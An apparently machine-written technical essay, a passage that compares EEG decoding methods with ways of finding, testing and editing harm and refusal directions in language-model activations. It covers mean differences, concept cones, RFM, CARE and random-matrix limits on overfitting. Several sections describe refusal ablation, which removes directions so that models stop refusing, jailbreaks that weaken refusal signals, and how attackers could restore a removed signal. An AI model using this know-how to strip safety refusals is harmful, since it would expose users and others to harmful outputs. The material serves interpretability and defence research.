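For one participant, the tutorial combined 55 electrodes and seven time intervals into 385 features, with 750 training samples. Ordinary LDA had a 25% error rate, worse than most classifiers that used only one interval. Shrinkage reduced the error to about 4%. When there were far fewer samples than features, shrinkage also clearly beat ordinary LDA and a version that selects features step by step, averaged over 13 participants and two typing systems.

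Language-model studies nearly always have fewer prompts than activation coordinates. The 256 training prompts of Arditi and colleagues can give a shared covariance estimate at most 254 nonzero eigenvalues, while an activation has thousands of coordinates. The estimate therefore has no inverse, and ordinary LDA can't be used. A difference in means avoids the problem because it is equivalent to LDA with maximum shrinkage (γ = 1). The ERP results suggest that γ below 1 could do better, but that is an inference from EEG, not a measurement in a language model.

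### How far the mean difference gets in models

The difference in mean activations detects harmful prompts quite well. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed this difference from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models. Scoring new prompts by their projection onto it gave an average AUROC of 0.975. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test prompts included three collections that were not used to compute the difference.

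A second direction, optimized directly for AUROC, reached 0.982 and lay only about 9° from the mean difference. The gain was larger at the low false-positive rates that matter for a practical detector. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the optimized direction caught 80% of the harmful ones, compared with 71% for the mean difference. A single linear score can therefore improve somewhat on the plain mean difference. The small angle is only limited evidence that the best direction lies close to the mean difference, because the optimizer started there and may have stayed nearby.

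Llorente-Saguer also projected the mean difference out of the activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. In the four chat models, AUROC fell to 0.60 on average. With activations from the last token of the chat template, it fell to 0.78.

The new direction was again a linear score, so the test could detect further differences in means, for example on the prompt collections that the fitting left out, but not a pure difference in variance. If two classes have equal means and symmetric distributions, any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever their variances. The result therefore does not establish that the mean difference holds most of the harm signal.

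Combining tokens can also turn a difference in variance across tokens into a difference in means between prompts. In the main experiments, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens in the prompt. Suppose a coordinate averages zero in both classes but has a standard deviation of 2 across the tokens of a harmful prompt and 1 across those of a harmless one. With 20 independent tokens, the largest value averages about 3.7 for harmful prompts and 1.9 for harmless ones. EEG decoders do something similar on purpose when they compute the log variance of each trial and pass it to LDA. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the effect explains the result. Still, the choice of how to combine tokens matters, since the maximum over tokens and the last token gave directions about 73° apart in the same models.

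The experiments of Arditi and colleagues add causal evidence. Adding their vector and projecting it out reveal different things about mean and variance.

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts the mean but leaves the covariance unchanged. At the layer and token where Arditi and colleagues computed their vector, adding it moves the harmless mean to the harmful mean. The models then refused harmless requests, so a shift in the mean is enough to cause refusal, with no change in covariance at that layer. Projection is a less specific test because it removes both the gap between the means and all the variance along that direction.

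The study can't show that variance is irrelevant. All its candidate vectors were differences in means, so it could not have selected a direction along which harmful and harmless inputs differ only in variance.

### Several refusal directions

The difference between two class means gives only one direction at a given layer and token. But if refusal involves several directions, that isn't necessarily evidence of a signal in the variance.

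Two equally common kinds of harmful prompt could lie on opposite sides of the harmless prompts along some direction. Say one has a mean 3 units above the harmless mean, the other has a mean 3 units below, and all three groups have a variance of 1. Together, the harmful prompts then have the same mean as the harmless ones but a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. A difference in means misses this direction, while CSP gives it a variance ratio of 10. Separating the two kinds first would show a difference in means for each. Part of what looks like a difference in variance may therefore be a mixture of means, which is one reason to compute refusal directions by category.

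Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several refusal directions without relying on the mean or variance of activations. They used gradient descent to train a vector so that adding it causes refusals, while removing it prevents them and leaves answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, removing such a vector lowered scores 40% less on average than removing the difference in means.

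They then trained sets of perpendicular vectors so that every mixture with non-negative weights would also work. They call the set of these mixtures a *concept cone*. They left out negative weights because those could push against refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though more of the sampled directions failed as the dimension grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones.

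One of their experiments comes close to testing a direction with no mean signal. They trained a refusal direction w perpendicular to the difference in means d, so w'd = 0 and the two class averages along w are equal at the layer and token that supplied d. However, removing w also weakened the mean-difference direction in later layers, so it may have affected refusal partly by changing the mean signal there.

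To deal with this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that barely affect each other at any layer. They found several that still influenced refusal, though the later ones had weaker effects. Together, the directions had a larger effect than any one alone, which suggests that they act through at least partly separate mechanisms.

This is good evidence that refusal is not confined to one direction. It doesn't show whether harmful and harmless activations differ in variance along the extra directions, because the paper doesn't make that comparison. The search also depends partly on the mean difference, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the mean-difference direction to generate the example answers and refusals they trained on. They acknowledge that sharing the same targets may limit how distinct their directions are.

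### What RFM-AGOP can detect

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) obtains several directions with much less computation. The recursive feature machine (RFM) first fits a smooth, nonlinear function f that predicts whether an activation came from a harmful or a harmless prompt. It then takes the gradient of f at each training activation, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages the resulting matrices to get the average gradient outer product (AGOP). RFM uses the AGOP to weight the differences between activations, refits f, and repeats the process, often about six times. The leading eigenvectors of the final matrix are the directions along which the prediction changes fastest.

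This procedure can respond to means and variances alike. Suppose the fitted function is

f(x) = x1 + x2²

where x2 averages zero and has variance v. The first term is useful when the classes differ in their mean along x1, and the second when they differ in their variance along x2. The gradient is (1, 2x2), so the AGOP is diag(1, 4v), and both coordinates appear as eigenvectors. With a purely linear f, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the AGOP would have only one direction. RFM can therefore find variance signals that a difference in means misses, but its eigenvalues don't reveal which kind of signal each direction carries.

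Winninger compared RFM with the difference in means, concept cones, and a method that computes a mean difference for each topic cluster. The training data were 500 pairs of harmful prompts and similar harmless ones in four languages. The comparison measured how much refusal remained in five Qwen models after removing the directions each method found.

With one direction each, RFM did better than the difference in means on two models, about the same on two and worse on one. With several directions, RFM usually did best, most clearly on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, where no single direction from any method had much effect. On the 14-billion-parameter model, even five directions left most refusals in place. RFM took seconds on a laptop, while the cone search took hours.

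The paper gives less evidence for the comparison with linear probes, which are classifiers that learn one weight per coordinate. It mentions a probe among the baselines for removing refusal, but its results table doesn't include one. It does report that probes on Qwen 3 8B exceeded 95% accuracy on a narrow, mostly English set of prompts and did clearly worse on the more varied multilingual set. Winninger interprets this as a sign that refusal is nonlinear when the prompts are diverse. That may be right, but 500 pairs might also be too few to fit a good linear probe across four languages and many topics.

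Adding the first RFM direction made Qwen 3 8B refuse harmless prompts. Adding the second induced some refusals but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. A direction might matter when removed but not when added if it carries a variance signal, which has no sign. Winninger mentions an implementation mistake as another possible explanation. Refusals were also difficult to judge, and the two models that graded the answers agreed only 84% of the time.

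### Attempts to separate variance from mean

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) make the most direct attempt to answer this in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*. For each sentence, they averaged the final-layer activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, and of BERT, an older text encoder. They reduced these averages to 50 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian to each class of 100 sentences, and split the symmetric KL divergence between the Gaussians into a mean part and a covariance part. This is the many-dimensional version of the formula above.

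The covariance part made up 43% of the divergence between sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare in GPT-OSS, and 40% in BERT. It made up 93–94% of the divergence between hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. If we take these figures at face value, hateful tweets would differ from non-hateful ones almost entirely in the variance of their activations.

The reported covariance share of 93–94% is no evidence of a variance signal, because the total difference is small and noise alone can easily produce a share that large. With 100 samples in 50 dimensions, the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix is on average 99/48, or about 2.06, times too large. If both classes came from the same Gaussian, the covariance part would average 50 × 2.06 − 50, or about 53, and the mean part about 2. The covariance share would then be roughly 96%. This calculation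 assumes ordinary covariance estimates and ignores the step that chose the 50 dimensions.

Ponde and colleagues ran a better test. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and compared the actual covariance difference with the differences between the shuffled groups. For hate speech, the p-value was 0.025 in GPT-OSS and 0.130 in BERT, while for the academic topics it was below 0.001 in both models. They conclude that neither the means nor the covariances reliably separate the two kinds of tweet.

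This result is weak evidence about refusal. The tweets are statements, not requests, and people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. Averaging activations over a whole sentence at the last layer is also quite different from reading them at the end of a chat prompt at a middle layer. Even the mean signal was almost absent for the tweets, whereas it is strong for harmful requests.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) separates the mean from the variance differently. It subtracts the harmless average from each harmful activation. The average of the results is the usual difference in means, and their spread around that average defines a refusal subspace. But the subtraction shifts every harmful activation equally, so this spread is the same as that of the original harmful activations. It could include variation in topic or length that also occurs among harmless prompts.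 CSP avoids this by dividing by the variance of the other class.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) measured how much the activation subspaces of mathematics questions and two collections of harmful prompts overlap. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics questions, so the paper found no evidence of a distinct safety subspace. This is evidence against a large pattern of variation shared by harmful prompts, but an overlap measure can miss small patterns. For example, a direction with variances of 0.4 and 0.1 in the two classes has the same variance ratio as one with variances of 4 and 1, but it could easily be missed among directions with variances of 100.

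The success of CARE doesn't settle the question either. It chooses directions by variance alone, but removing 256 of them may also remove much of the gap between the means. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) criticizes mean-based methods for not accounting for differences in covariance.

One could check this directly, with little compute, by measuring the mean gap and the two class variances along each direction from CARE, a concept cone or RFM, using prompts that were not used to find that direction. Noise is a much smaller problem when measuring one direction at a time. With 100 prompts per class and no real difference between the classes, the mean and variance parts of D would each average about 0.02, whereas a variance ratio of 4 would give a variance part of 1.125.

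## Does a direction that detects harm also control refusal?

A brain-computer interface only reads signals. If a spatial filter picks up muscle tension instead of brain activity, the decoder may become unreliable, but nothing changes in the brain. Researchers who study language models often also edit activations along the directions they find. A direction that detects a signal very well can still be a poor choice for editing, because the edit's effect also depends on how the signal enters the activations and on what later layers do with it.

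In several models, adding a harm direction computed as a difference in means causes refusals. But some very accurate detectors of related properties have failed to control the model's behavior, and neither a detector's accuracy nor its angle to the refusal direction reliably predicts whether it will work.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they used classifiers to locate the source of a brain signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut. A classifier gives each channel a weight, but the weights don't reliably show where the signal is present, because channels without it can get large weights and channels with it can get small ones.

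The reason is that a filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, as in the earlier two-electrode examples. Let channel 1 record a signal s plus some noise n, and channel 2 only the noise:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

The best filter for s is again w = (1, −1), which gives channels 1 and 2 weights of equal size, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. The pattern, which is the direction along which s enters the data, is (1, 0).

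Haufe and colleagues show how to get from a filter to its pattern using the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

a = Σw / (w'Σw)

The numerator is the covariance of each channel with the filter's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output. Each entry of a is therefore the average change in one channel when the filter output rises by 1. In the example, if s and n are uncorrelated and s has variance v, then Σw = (v, 0) and w'Σw = v, which gives a = (1, 0). The filter and the pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but brain recordings rarely meet that condition.

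The difference in means is also a pattern. The LDA filter is w = C⁻¹d, and multiplying it by C gives back d, the difference in means. So a trained linear classifier (a *probe*) is a filter, and under LDA's assumptions the difference in means is its pattern rather than a second estimate of the same vector. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The formula again recovers the pattern (1, 0).

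### Three ways to remove a signal

Take s = 2 and n = 5, so that the data are (7, 5). The following edits all aim to remove s.

| Edit | Result for (7, 5) | Result in general |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter (1, −1) | (6, 6) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) |
| Project out the pattern (1, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, n) |
| Subtract the pattern times the filter output | (5, 5) | (n, n) |

Projecting out the filter leaves half of the signal in channel 1 and puts the other half into channel 2, which had none before. The filter's output is now zero, so anyone who used it to check the edit would conclude that the edit had worked. A new detector trained on the edited data could still find s, but less accurately because the noise no longer cancels.

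Projecting out the pattern removes s, but it also removes the noise in channel 1. In a language model, that "noise" could be information the model needs. Arditi and colleagues make this kind of edit when they project out everything along the difference in means.

The third edit is

x → x − a(w'x)

It removes s and leaves n unchanged. When the concept has two classes, LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Reblitz-Richardson uses, makes the same correction apart from a constant shift.

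The same logic applies to steering. Adding the filter (1, −1) to the data raises s by 2 but also lowers n by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and doesn't change n, so the pattern looks like the better steering vector.

The formula counts everything that varies with the filter output as part of the pattern, including any confound in the training prompts. The covariance matrix also describes only the data, so the formula doesn't account for how the model uses them. If a later layer responds only to channel 2, adding the filter affects that layer but adding the pattern doesn't. The calculation can help choose which vector to try first, but only an intervention can show whether it works.

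### What CARE's printed operator does

CARE's operator I − UU' is a projection if the retained directions in U have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. But Fu and colleagues scale them so that U'C_bU = I, which gives each direction's output a variance of 1 on benign inputs. With this scaling, I − UU' is generally not a projection.

If a retained direction u lies along an axis where the benign variance is 0.25, the scaling requires 0.25 × (length of u)² = 1, so u has length 2. The operator then multiplies the component along that axis by 1 − 2² = −3, which reverses the component and triples its size instead of removing it.

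For a benign variance v along such an axis, the multiplier is 1 − 1/v:

| Benign variance | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −99 |
| 0.25 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

Only a variance of exactly 1 gives a clean removal. The earlier example of CARE's update didn't show this problem because its benign variance along the retained axis was 1. The result also depends on the units. Doubling every activation quadruples v and changes the multiplier, but it wouldn't change how a true projection behaves.

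The noise example gives an even stranger result. If s has a benign variance of 1, CARE's scaled direction is exactly (1, −1), and

I − uu' = [0 1; 1 0]

This matrix swaps the two channels. The data (7, 5) become (5, 7), and the whole signal survives in channel 2.

With β = 1, CARE's full update, including the benign reference activation b, is equivalent to

x → b + P(x − b)

If the multiplier is −3, an activation that starts 1 unit above the benign reference ends up 3 units below it. Such a strong push away from the malicious side might well stop attacks, but it would do so by steering, and CARE's theory of removing a malicious subspace wouldn't explain the result.

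In the supplement, Fu and colleagues set a "projection strength" of 4.5, but their equations contain no parameter with that name. If it multiplies UU', the update would multiply the component along even a properly scaled direction by −3.5. If it is β, the update replaces the component with 4.5 times the benign one, so neither version simply removes the component.

One repair is to replace U with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. This gives a true projection, but it projects out filters, so in the noise example it would leave s/2 in both channels. A better repair uses the patterns. With CARE's scaling, they are simply the columns of C_bU, and the edit becomes

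x → x − C_bUU'x

In the noise example this gives (5, 5), as it should. The malicious covariance matrix gives the same patterns, because C_m u = λC_b u for every retained direction and the λ cancels in the formula. CARE's printed operator therefore needs one more matrix to remove exactly what its filters detect. This calculation doesn't show that the corrected edit would stop more attacks.

Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a step that makes the columns of U perpendicular and gives them length 1. The released code may contain one, in which case the published results come from a proper projection. CARE's small loss of general ability suggests this, since multiplying many components by −99 would probably have ruined the model's answers. But the loss would also be small if the benign variances along the retained directions were mostly above 0.5, so we can't tell from the results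 alone which operator produced them.

### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao and colleagues' *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request while still classifying it as harmless. It also reports that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal.

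A detector can use this without editing anything. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation is closer to those of harmful or harmless prompts. It correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content. The harm signal was still present in many cases where the model failed to refuse.

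The two directions differ most clearly in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few subnetworks. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) gave it pairs of malicious and benign prompts in six languages. They computed a harm direction from activations on the prompts, and a refusal direction from the difference between refused and accepted requests at the point where the model gives its verdict. The two directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10.

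The harm direction can also steer a model toward refusal. Kompella and Mahajan took malicious requests that the model had accepted and added the harm direction at layer 10 while the model generated each token. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% for a random vector of the same length. It refused only 4% of benign requests. The 65% rate is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 50% to 78% and the same layer gave 80% in a separate comparison of layers, but the gap from the random vector is still large.

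The refusal direction did much worse, producing a refusal in at most one of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to say much, but the result suggests that a direction computed from refusals may not be the best way to cause them.

Kompella and Mahajan also found that the harm direction influenced refusal only when they kept adding it throughout the answer. When they added it during a single pass through the model, refusal words became more likely according to the activations at layer 10. The effect faded within about two layers and had vanished by the output, so a one-step test would have missed the direction's influence on refusal.

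A simple calculation shows how a direction can control refusal while being perpendicular to it. Let the first coordinate h hold the harm signal and the second coordinate r hold the refusal signal, and suppose a later layer adds h to r:

(h, r) → (h, r + h)

The harm direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But raising the harm coordinate h by 1 also raises the refusal coordinate r by 1 at the next layer. This happens because the layer reads from the harm direction and writes to the refusal direction, an effect that a cosine measured at one layer doesn't capture.

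Reblitz-Richardson found evidence that a harm direction helps control refusal in OLMo-3. Using 42 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of their activations and measured how much of the refusal response moved with them. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a larger subspace of moral content, whereas for moral judgments, larger swaps kept adding to the effect. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore depends on the harm signal, though about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral subspace. The result may not hold for other model families. In Llama, refusal appeared to depend on broader moral content, and the Qwen sample was too small to tell.

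A cosine also has to be compared with the values that unrelated directions produce by chance. In a space with 2,048 equally variable dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so 0.10 would be a weak but real similarity. But Reblitz-Richardson found that at the last template token, the activations of four models effectively varied in only 8 to 15 dimensions. Unrelated directions there can reach cosines of 0.4 or 0.5 by chance, so a cosine of 0.3 could be meaningless at that position even if it would show substantial similarity at another.

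*HARC* presents a fine-tuning method that strengthens the coupling between a model's harm and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response. This makes it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal without also suppressing the harm signal.

### When a good probe steers badly

The most detailed comparison of a probe with a difference in means concerns refusals for lack of knowledge, not refusals of harmful requests. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked small models factual questions they often couldn't answer. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions and gave wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, to 402. Kazei then examined which direction separates the confabulations from the refusals just before the model starts to answer.

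At the final layer, the angle between the probe and the difference in means was 63° (a cosine of about 0.46). The activations for wrong answers varied a lot along nearly the same axis that joined the two class averages, so the probe separated individual questions better by tilting away from that axis. The filter differs from the pattern in the noise example for the same reason.

Kazei found that the difference in means wasn't a pure refusal signal either, because it included information about the question's topic and recency. The probe was closer to the opening words of a refusal. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so recency was confounded with refusal. In theory, a difference in means is a better steering vector only if the two classes of prompt are well matched.

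Kazei then added the probe direction to the activation of the last prompt token. At 0.9 times the activation's length, this made 97% of the tested wrong answers begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of". But only 30% became actual refusals, and in the others the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without editing any activation, gave about the same refusal rate. The direction controlled how the answer began, and the rest followed from those opening words.

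Accuracy predicted the strength of this effect poorly. A probe trained on the activations just before the model's final normalization step separated the classes equally well but had only half the effect. Another direction came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidate features. Its cosine similarity with the probe direction was only 0.25, yet it produced the same openings at about half the steering strength.

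*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an even larger gap between detection and control. From layer 5 onward, its detector distinguished real from invented people, places or things with an AUROC of 1.000, but the direction that made the model refuse was about 83° from the detector's direction. On Gemma 2 2B, rotating the detector 15° toward the refusal direction made the model refuse 73% and 60% of the items in two new categories, with 1.8% false positives.

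The paper also found that the cosine did not predict which detectors would steer. Many directions can separate the same two classes, so the angle depends partly on which one the training procedure picks. Kompella and Mahajan's result supports this, since their harm direction steered well at a cosine of 0.10 or less.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions. The best detector was never the best steering vector in its main tests, which covered six combinations of model and concept. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means, and the same was true in 59 of 60 further combinations for truthfulness and sentiment. The filter-and-pattern calculation would predict this. But the difference in means itself wasn't always the best steering vector, and for the concept "unknown" the probe steered almost as strongly in two of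 the models.

Steering along a probe's direction sometimes has no useful effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations in several models, but steering along them corrected 0% of the errors. A failure to cause refusals would be more surprising, because a model can nearly always refuse but may not have the fact it needs to answer correctly.

### Testing an edit

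The main test of a detector is whether it classifies new examples correctly. An edit needs further tests, starting with its causal effect on complete answers. Kazei's 97% and 30% show how misleading an answer's first words can be. Phrase matching has a similar weakness, because an answer without "I'm sorry" might be harmful, harmless or nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore counted refusal phrases and separately used Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the answer was harmful. The Llama Guard 2 score matters more when the goal is to stop harmful answers.

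Steering experiments need random controls because any large enough push can change what a model does. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei found that a push of about 0.9 times the activation's length along the tested direction turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals, while random directions of the same size turned 3% to 20%. At about 0.3 times the length, the difference was clearer, with 30% for the tested direction and 3% to 7% for random ones. Controls should change the activation by the same amount as the real edit, so for CARE, matching the number of directions isn't enough. If the random directions had length 1 while CARE's had length 2 or more, the control would have been a much weaker edit.

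Researchers also need to measure over-refusal, because a defence could reach an attack success rate of zero by making the model refuse everything. This means counting refusals of harmless requests, especially ones that look harmful. CARE's results on OR-Bench showed that easy benign prompts can't replace these harder ones.

The model also has to keep its other abilities. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction and refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the score for moral judgment barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan tried to strengthen refusal by tripling the output of one component in the last layer. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose almost 24-fold, and the model refused none of the requests it had previously accepted. Halving the output of the last attention layer recovered 54% of refusals and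 raised perplexity by only 9%. The harm direction recovered 65%, but they didn't measure its effect on perplexity.

Pushing a model toward refusal can make its answers less accurate even when it predicts general text as well as before. When Kazei did this to Qwen3-1.7B on questions it had answered correctly, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 57%. Few of the answers became refusals, but about a third became wrong, and counting only refusals would have missed these errors.

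Finally, a defence needs testing against attackers who know how the edit works and optimize their inputs against the edited model. A detector used as a safeguard needs this test too, but an ordinary brain-computer interface doesn't, because it has no attacker. In the noise example, projecting out the filter leaves s/2 in each channel, so an attacker can restore the original signal strength in channel 1 by doubling s. Removing s completely would block that route but wouldn't guarantee that an attack fails, because the attacker could still look for another direction that influences refusal.

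## Why do variance-ratio filters overfit, and which regularization helps?

Most of the examples so far treated the covariance matrices as known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of trials or prompts, so the estimates contain errors. CSP picks the filter with the most extreme ratio of estimated variances, which is often one where the errors made the first variance too large and the second too small. With many dimensions and few samples, CSP can return a large ratio even when the classes don't differ.

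Overfitting is a much worse problem for language models than for EEG, because an activation has thousands of coordinates. In a broad comparison on EEG, a simple penalty on large filter weights was the most successful remedy. In language models, regularization greatly improves methods that invert a covariance matrix, but in the most direct test on harmful prompts, the regularized methods did only slightly better than the difference in means, which requires no inversion.

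### How large a ratio can noise produce?

Suppose both classes have the same covariance matrix, so the true variance ratio is 1 in every direction. If we pick one direction in advance and estimate its two variances from 200 samples per class, the estimated ratio will usually fall between about 0.75 and 1.3. If we use CSP to find the direction with the largest estimated ratio in a 100-dimensional space, with the same number of samples, that ratio will be about 14.

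This figure comes from random matrix theory. Let y1 and y2 be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples in each class. Dharmawansa, Johnstone and Onatski (2014), in *Local Asymptotic Normality of the spectrum of high-dimensional spiked F-ratios*, give the limit that the largest ratio approaches when the samples are independent and Gaussian and both numbers are large:

largest ratio = ((1 + h) / (1 − y2))², where h² = y1 + y2 − y1y2

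With 100 dimensions and 200 samples per class, y1 = y2 = 0.5, so h² = 0.75 and the largest variance ratio is (1.87/0.5)², or about 14. This result depends only on the ratio of dimensions to samples, so we can use the same formula to calculate how many samples a model with 4,096 coordinates would need.

| Samples per class, 100 dimensions | Samples per class, 4,096 dimensions | Largest ratio from noise | True ratio needed to stand out |
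|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 409,600 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 40,960 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 110 | 4,506 | about 480 | 22 |
| Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 4,096 | No limit | None is enough |

The last column follows from another result of Dharmawansa and colleagues. If the classes differ along one direction, the largest estimated ratio rises above the noise limit only when the true ratio exceeds the square root of that limit. With 100 dimensions and 200 samples per class, a direction with a true ratio of 3 would leave the largest estimated ratio at about 14, the same as if the classes did not differ.

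The smallest eigenvalues are just as misleading as the largest. With equal sample sizes, the smallest ratio from noise is 1 divided by the largest, so if the largest is 14, the smallest is about 0.07. An EEG researcher who kept three filters from each end of the list would have six filters that looked excellent, even though the data contained no signal.

Most of the error comes from the denominator. In the case with 200 samples, knowing C2 exactly would reduce the largest ratio from 14 to 2.9, while knowing C1 exactly would only reduce it to 11.7. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example that helps explain why. With 10 samples from a 10-dimensional Gaussian whose true variances are all 1, the largest estimated variance in three simulations was 2.91, 3.40 and 3.50, and the theoretical range of estimates is roughly 0 to 4. Overestimating the numerator can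 therefore inflate the ratio by a factor of about 4, but a denominator close to zero can make it arbitrarily large.

### Too few prompts for thousands of coordinates

With the 128 prompts per class that Arditi and colleagues used, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the benign activations don't vary along thousands of directions. Harmful activations will vary along some of these, which makes CSP's variance ratio infinite. This would happen even if both groups came from the same distribution.

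Overfitting would remain a serious problem even with much larger datasets. Suppose a method like CARE had 8,192 independent activations per class in 4,096 dimensions, and the classes didn't differ. Under the same theory, the 256 leading directions would all have estimated ratios between about 7 and 14, but their ratios on new data would average about 1. A large eigenvalue on the training data is therefore not evidence of a harm subspace, and researchers should measure the ratios again on prompts they didn't use to find the directions.

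Using many tokens from each prompt adds less independent data than using the same number of tokens from separate prompts, because tokens from one prompt share its topic and style, and each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. Taking 64 tokens from each of 128 prompts gives 8,192 activations per class, but if all 64 activations from each prompt were identical, only 128 would be distinct. Real prompts fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so the noise will usually be larger than the formula gives for that number of tokens. A held-out test should also leave out whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same prompt are not independent.

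EEG samples within a trial are also correlated, but EEG has far fewer dimensions. In the comparison discussed below, Lotte and Guan used two seconds of each trial, filtered to 8–30 cycles per second, so each trial gave at most about 88 independent samples (twice the bandwidth times the duration). Their smallest training set had 28 trials and 118 electrodes. If half the trials belonged to each class, each class had at most about 1,200 independent samples, roughly 10 times the number of electrodes. A language-model study would need more than 40,000 independent prompts per class to reach the same ratio.

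Researchers could first reduce the activations to a few dimensions, for example with principal component analysis. This helps a lot, but with 128 prompts per class, even 10 dimensions would give a variance ratio of about 2.3 from noise alone. Principal component analysis also discards directions with little total variance, some of which might have a large ratio.

### Why the difference in means needs less data

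The difference in means is also noisy, but its error grows much more slowly. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the true difference between the class means has length 8. With 128 prompts per class, the error variance in each coordinate of the estimated difference is

1/128 + 1/128 = 1/64

The squared errors add up to about 4,096/64 = 64 over all coordinates, so the error vector also has a length of about 8. It is almost perpendicular to the true difference, because random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly always are. The cosine between the estimated and true differences is therefore about

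8 / √(64 + 64) = 0.71

With 128 prompts per class, half of the squared length of the estimated difference in means lies along the correct direction, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.71. This estimate is imperfect but usable, and with 512 prompts per class the cosine would be 0.89. With the same 128 prompts per class, CSP's top-ranked filters would all have infinite variance ratios.

Measurements suggest that steering vectors are often more stable than in this example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) took 500 pairs of activations, computed mean differences from subsets of them, and compared these with the mean difference from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the reference vector includes the subset's own samples. If the noise variance is inversely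 proportional to the number of pairs, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true difference. Pairing probably helps by cancelling content the two members share. Real activations also tend to vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which reduces the total noise.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering worked better with more examples, even though the raw difference between the two averages became smaller. The calculation above also helps explain this result. Noise stretches the estimated difference from 8 to about 11.3 with 128 prompts per class, but only to 8.9 with 512, so the shorter vector is closer to the true difference. Small datasets also worked best with weak steering, while larger ones tolerated stronger steering. This would make sense if a stronger push along a noisy vector also adds more noise to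 the activation.

LDA falls between these two methods because it inverts an estimated covariance matrix but doesn't search for an extreme variance ratio. If the class means are known and the data are Gaussian with equal covariances, LDA with an estimated covariance matrix keeps about a fraction 1 − y of the divergence it would achieve with the true one, where y is the number of coordinates divided by the total number of samples. With twice as many samples as coordinates, LDA loses about half of the divergence, and it loses nearly all of it as the two numbers become equal.

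### Two places to regularize CSP

Lotte and Guan divide the remedies for overfitting into two groups. One group changes the covariance estimates before CSP uses them. The simplest version is shrinkage toward the identity matrix:

C → (1 − γ)C + γI

EEG researchers can also shrink the estimate toward covariance matrices from other people. The other group leaves the covariance matrices alone and adds a penalty to the denominator of the variance ratio:

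J(w) = w'C1w / (w'C2w + αw'Kw)

The matrix K determines which filters the penalty discourages, and α sets its strength. We still find the best filter by solving an eigenvalue problem, with C2 + αK in place of C2. But the smallest eigenvalues no longer give good filters for the other class, because minimizing the new ratio would favour filters with a large penalty. So we have to solve the problem again with the two classes swapped, and take the largest eigenvalues both times.

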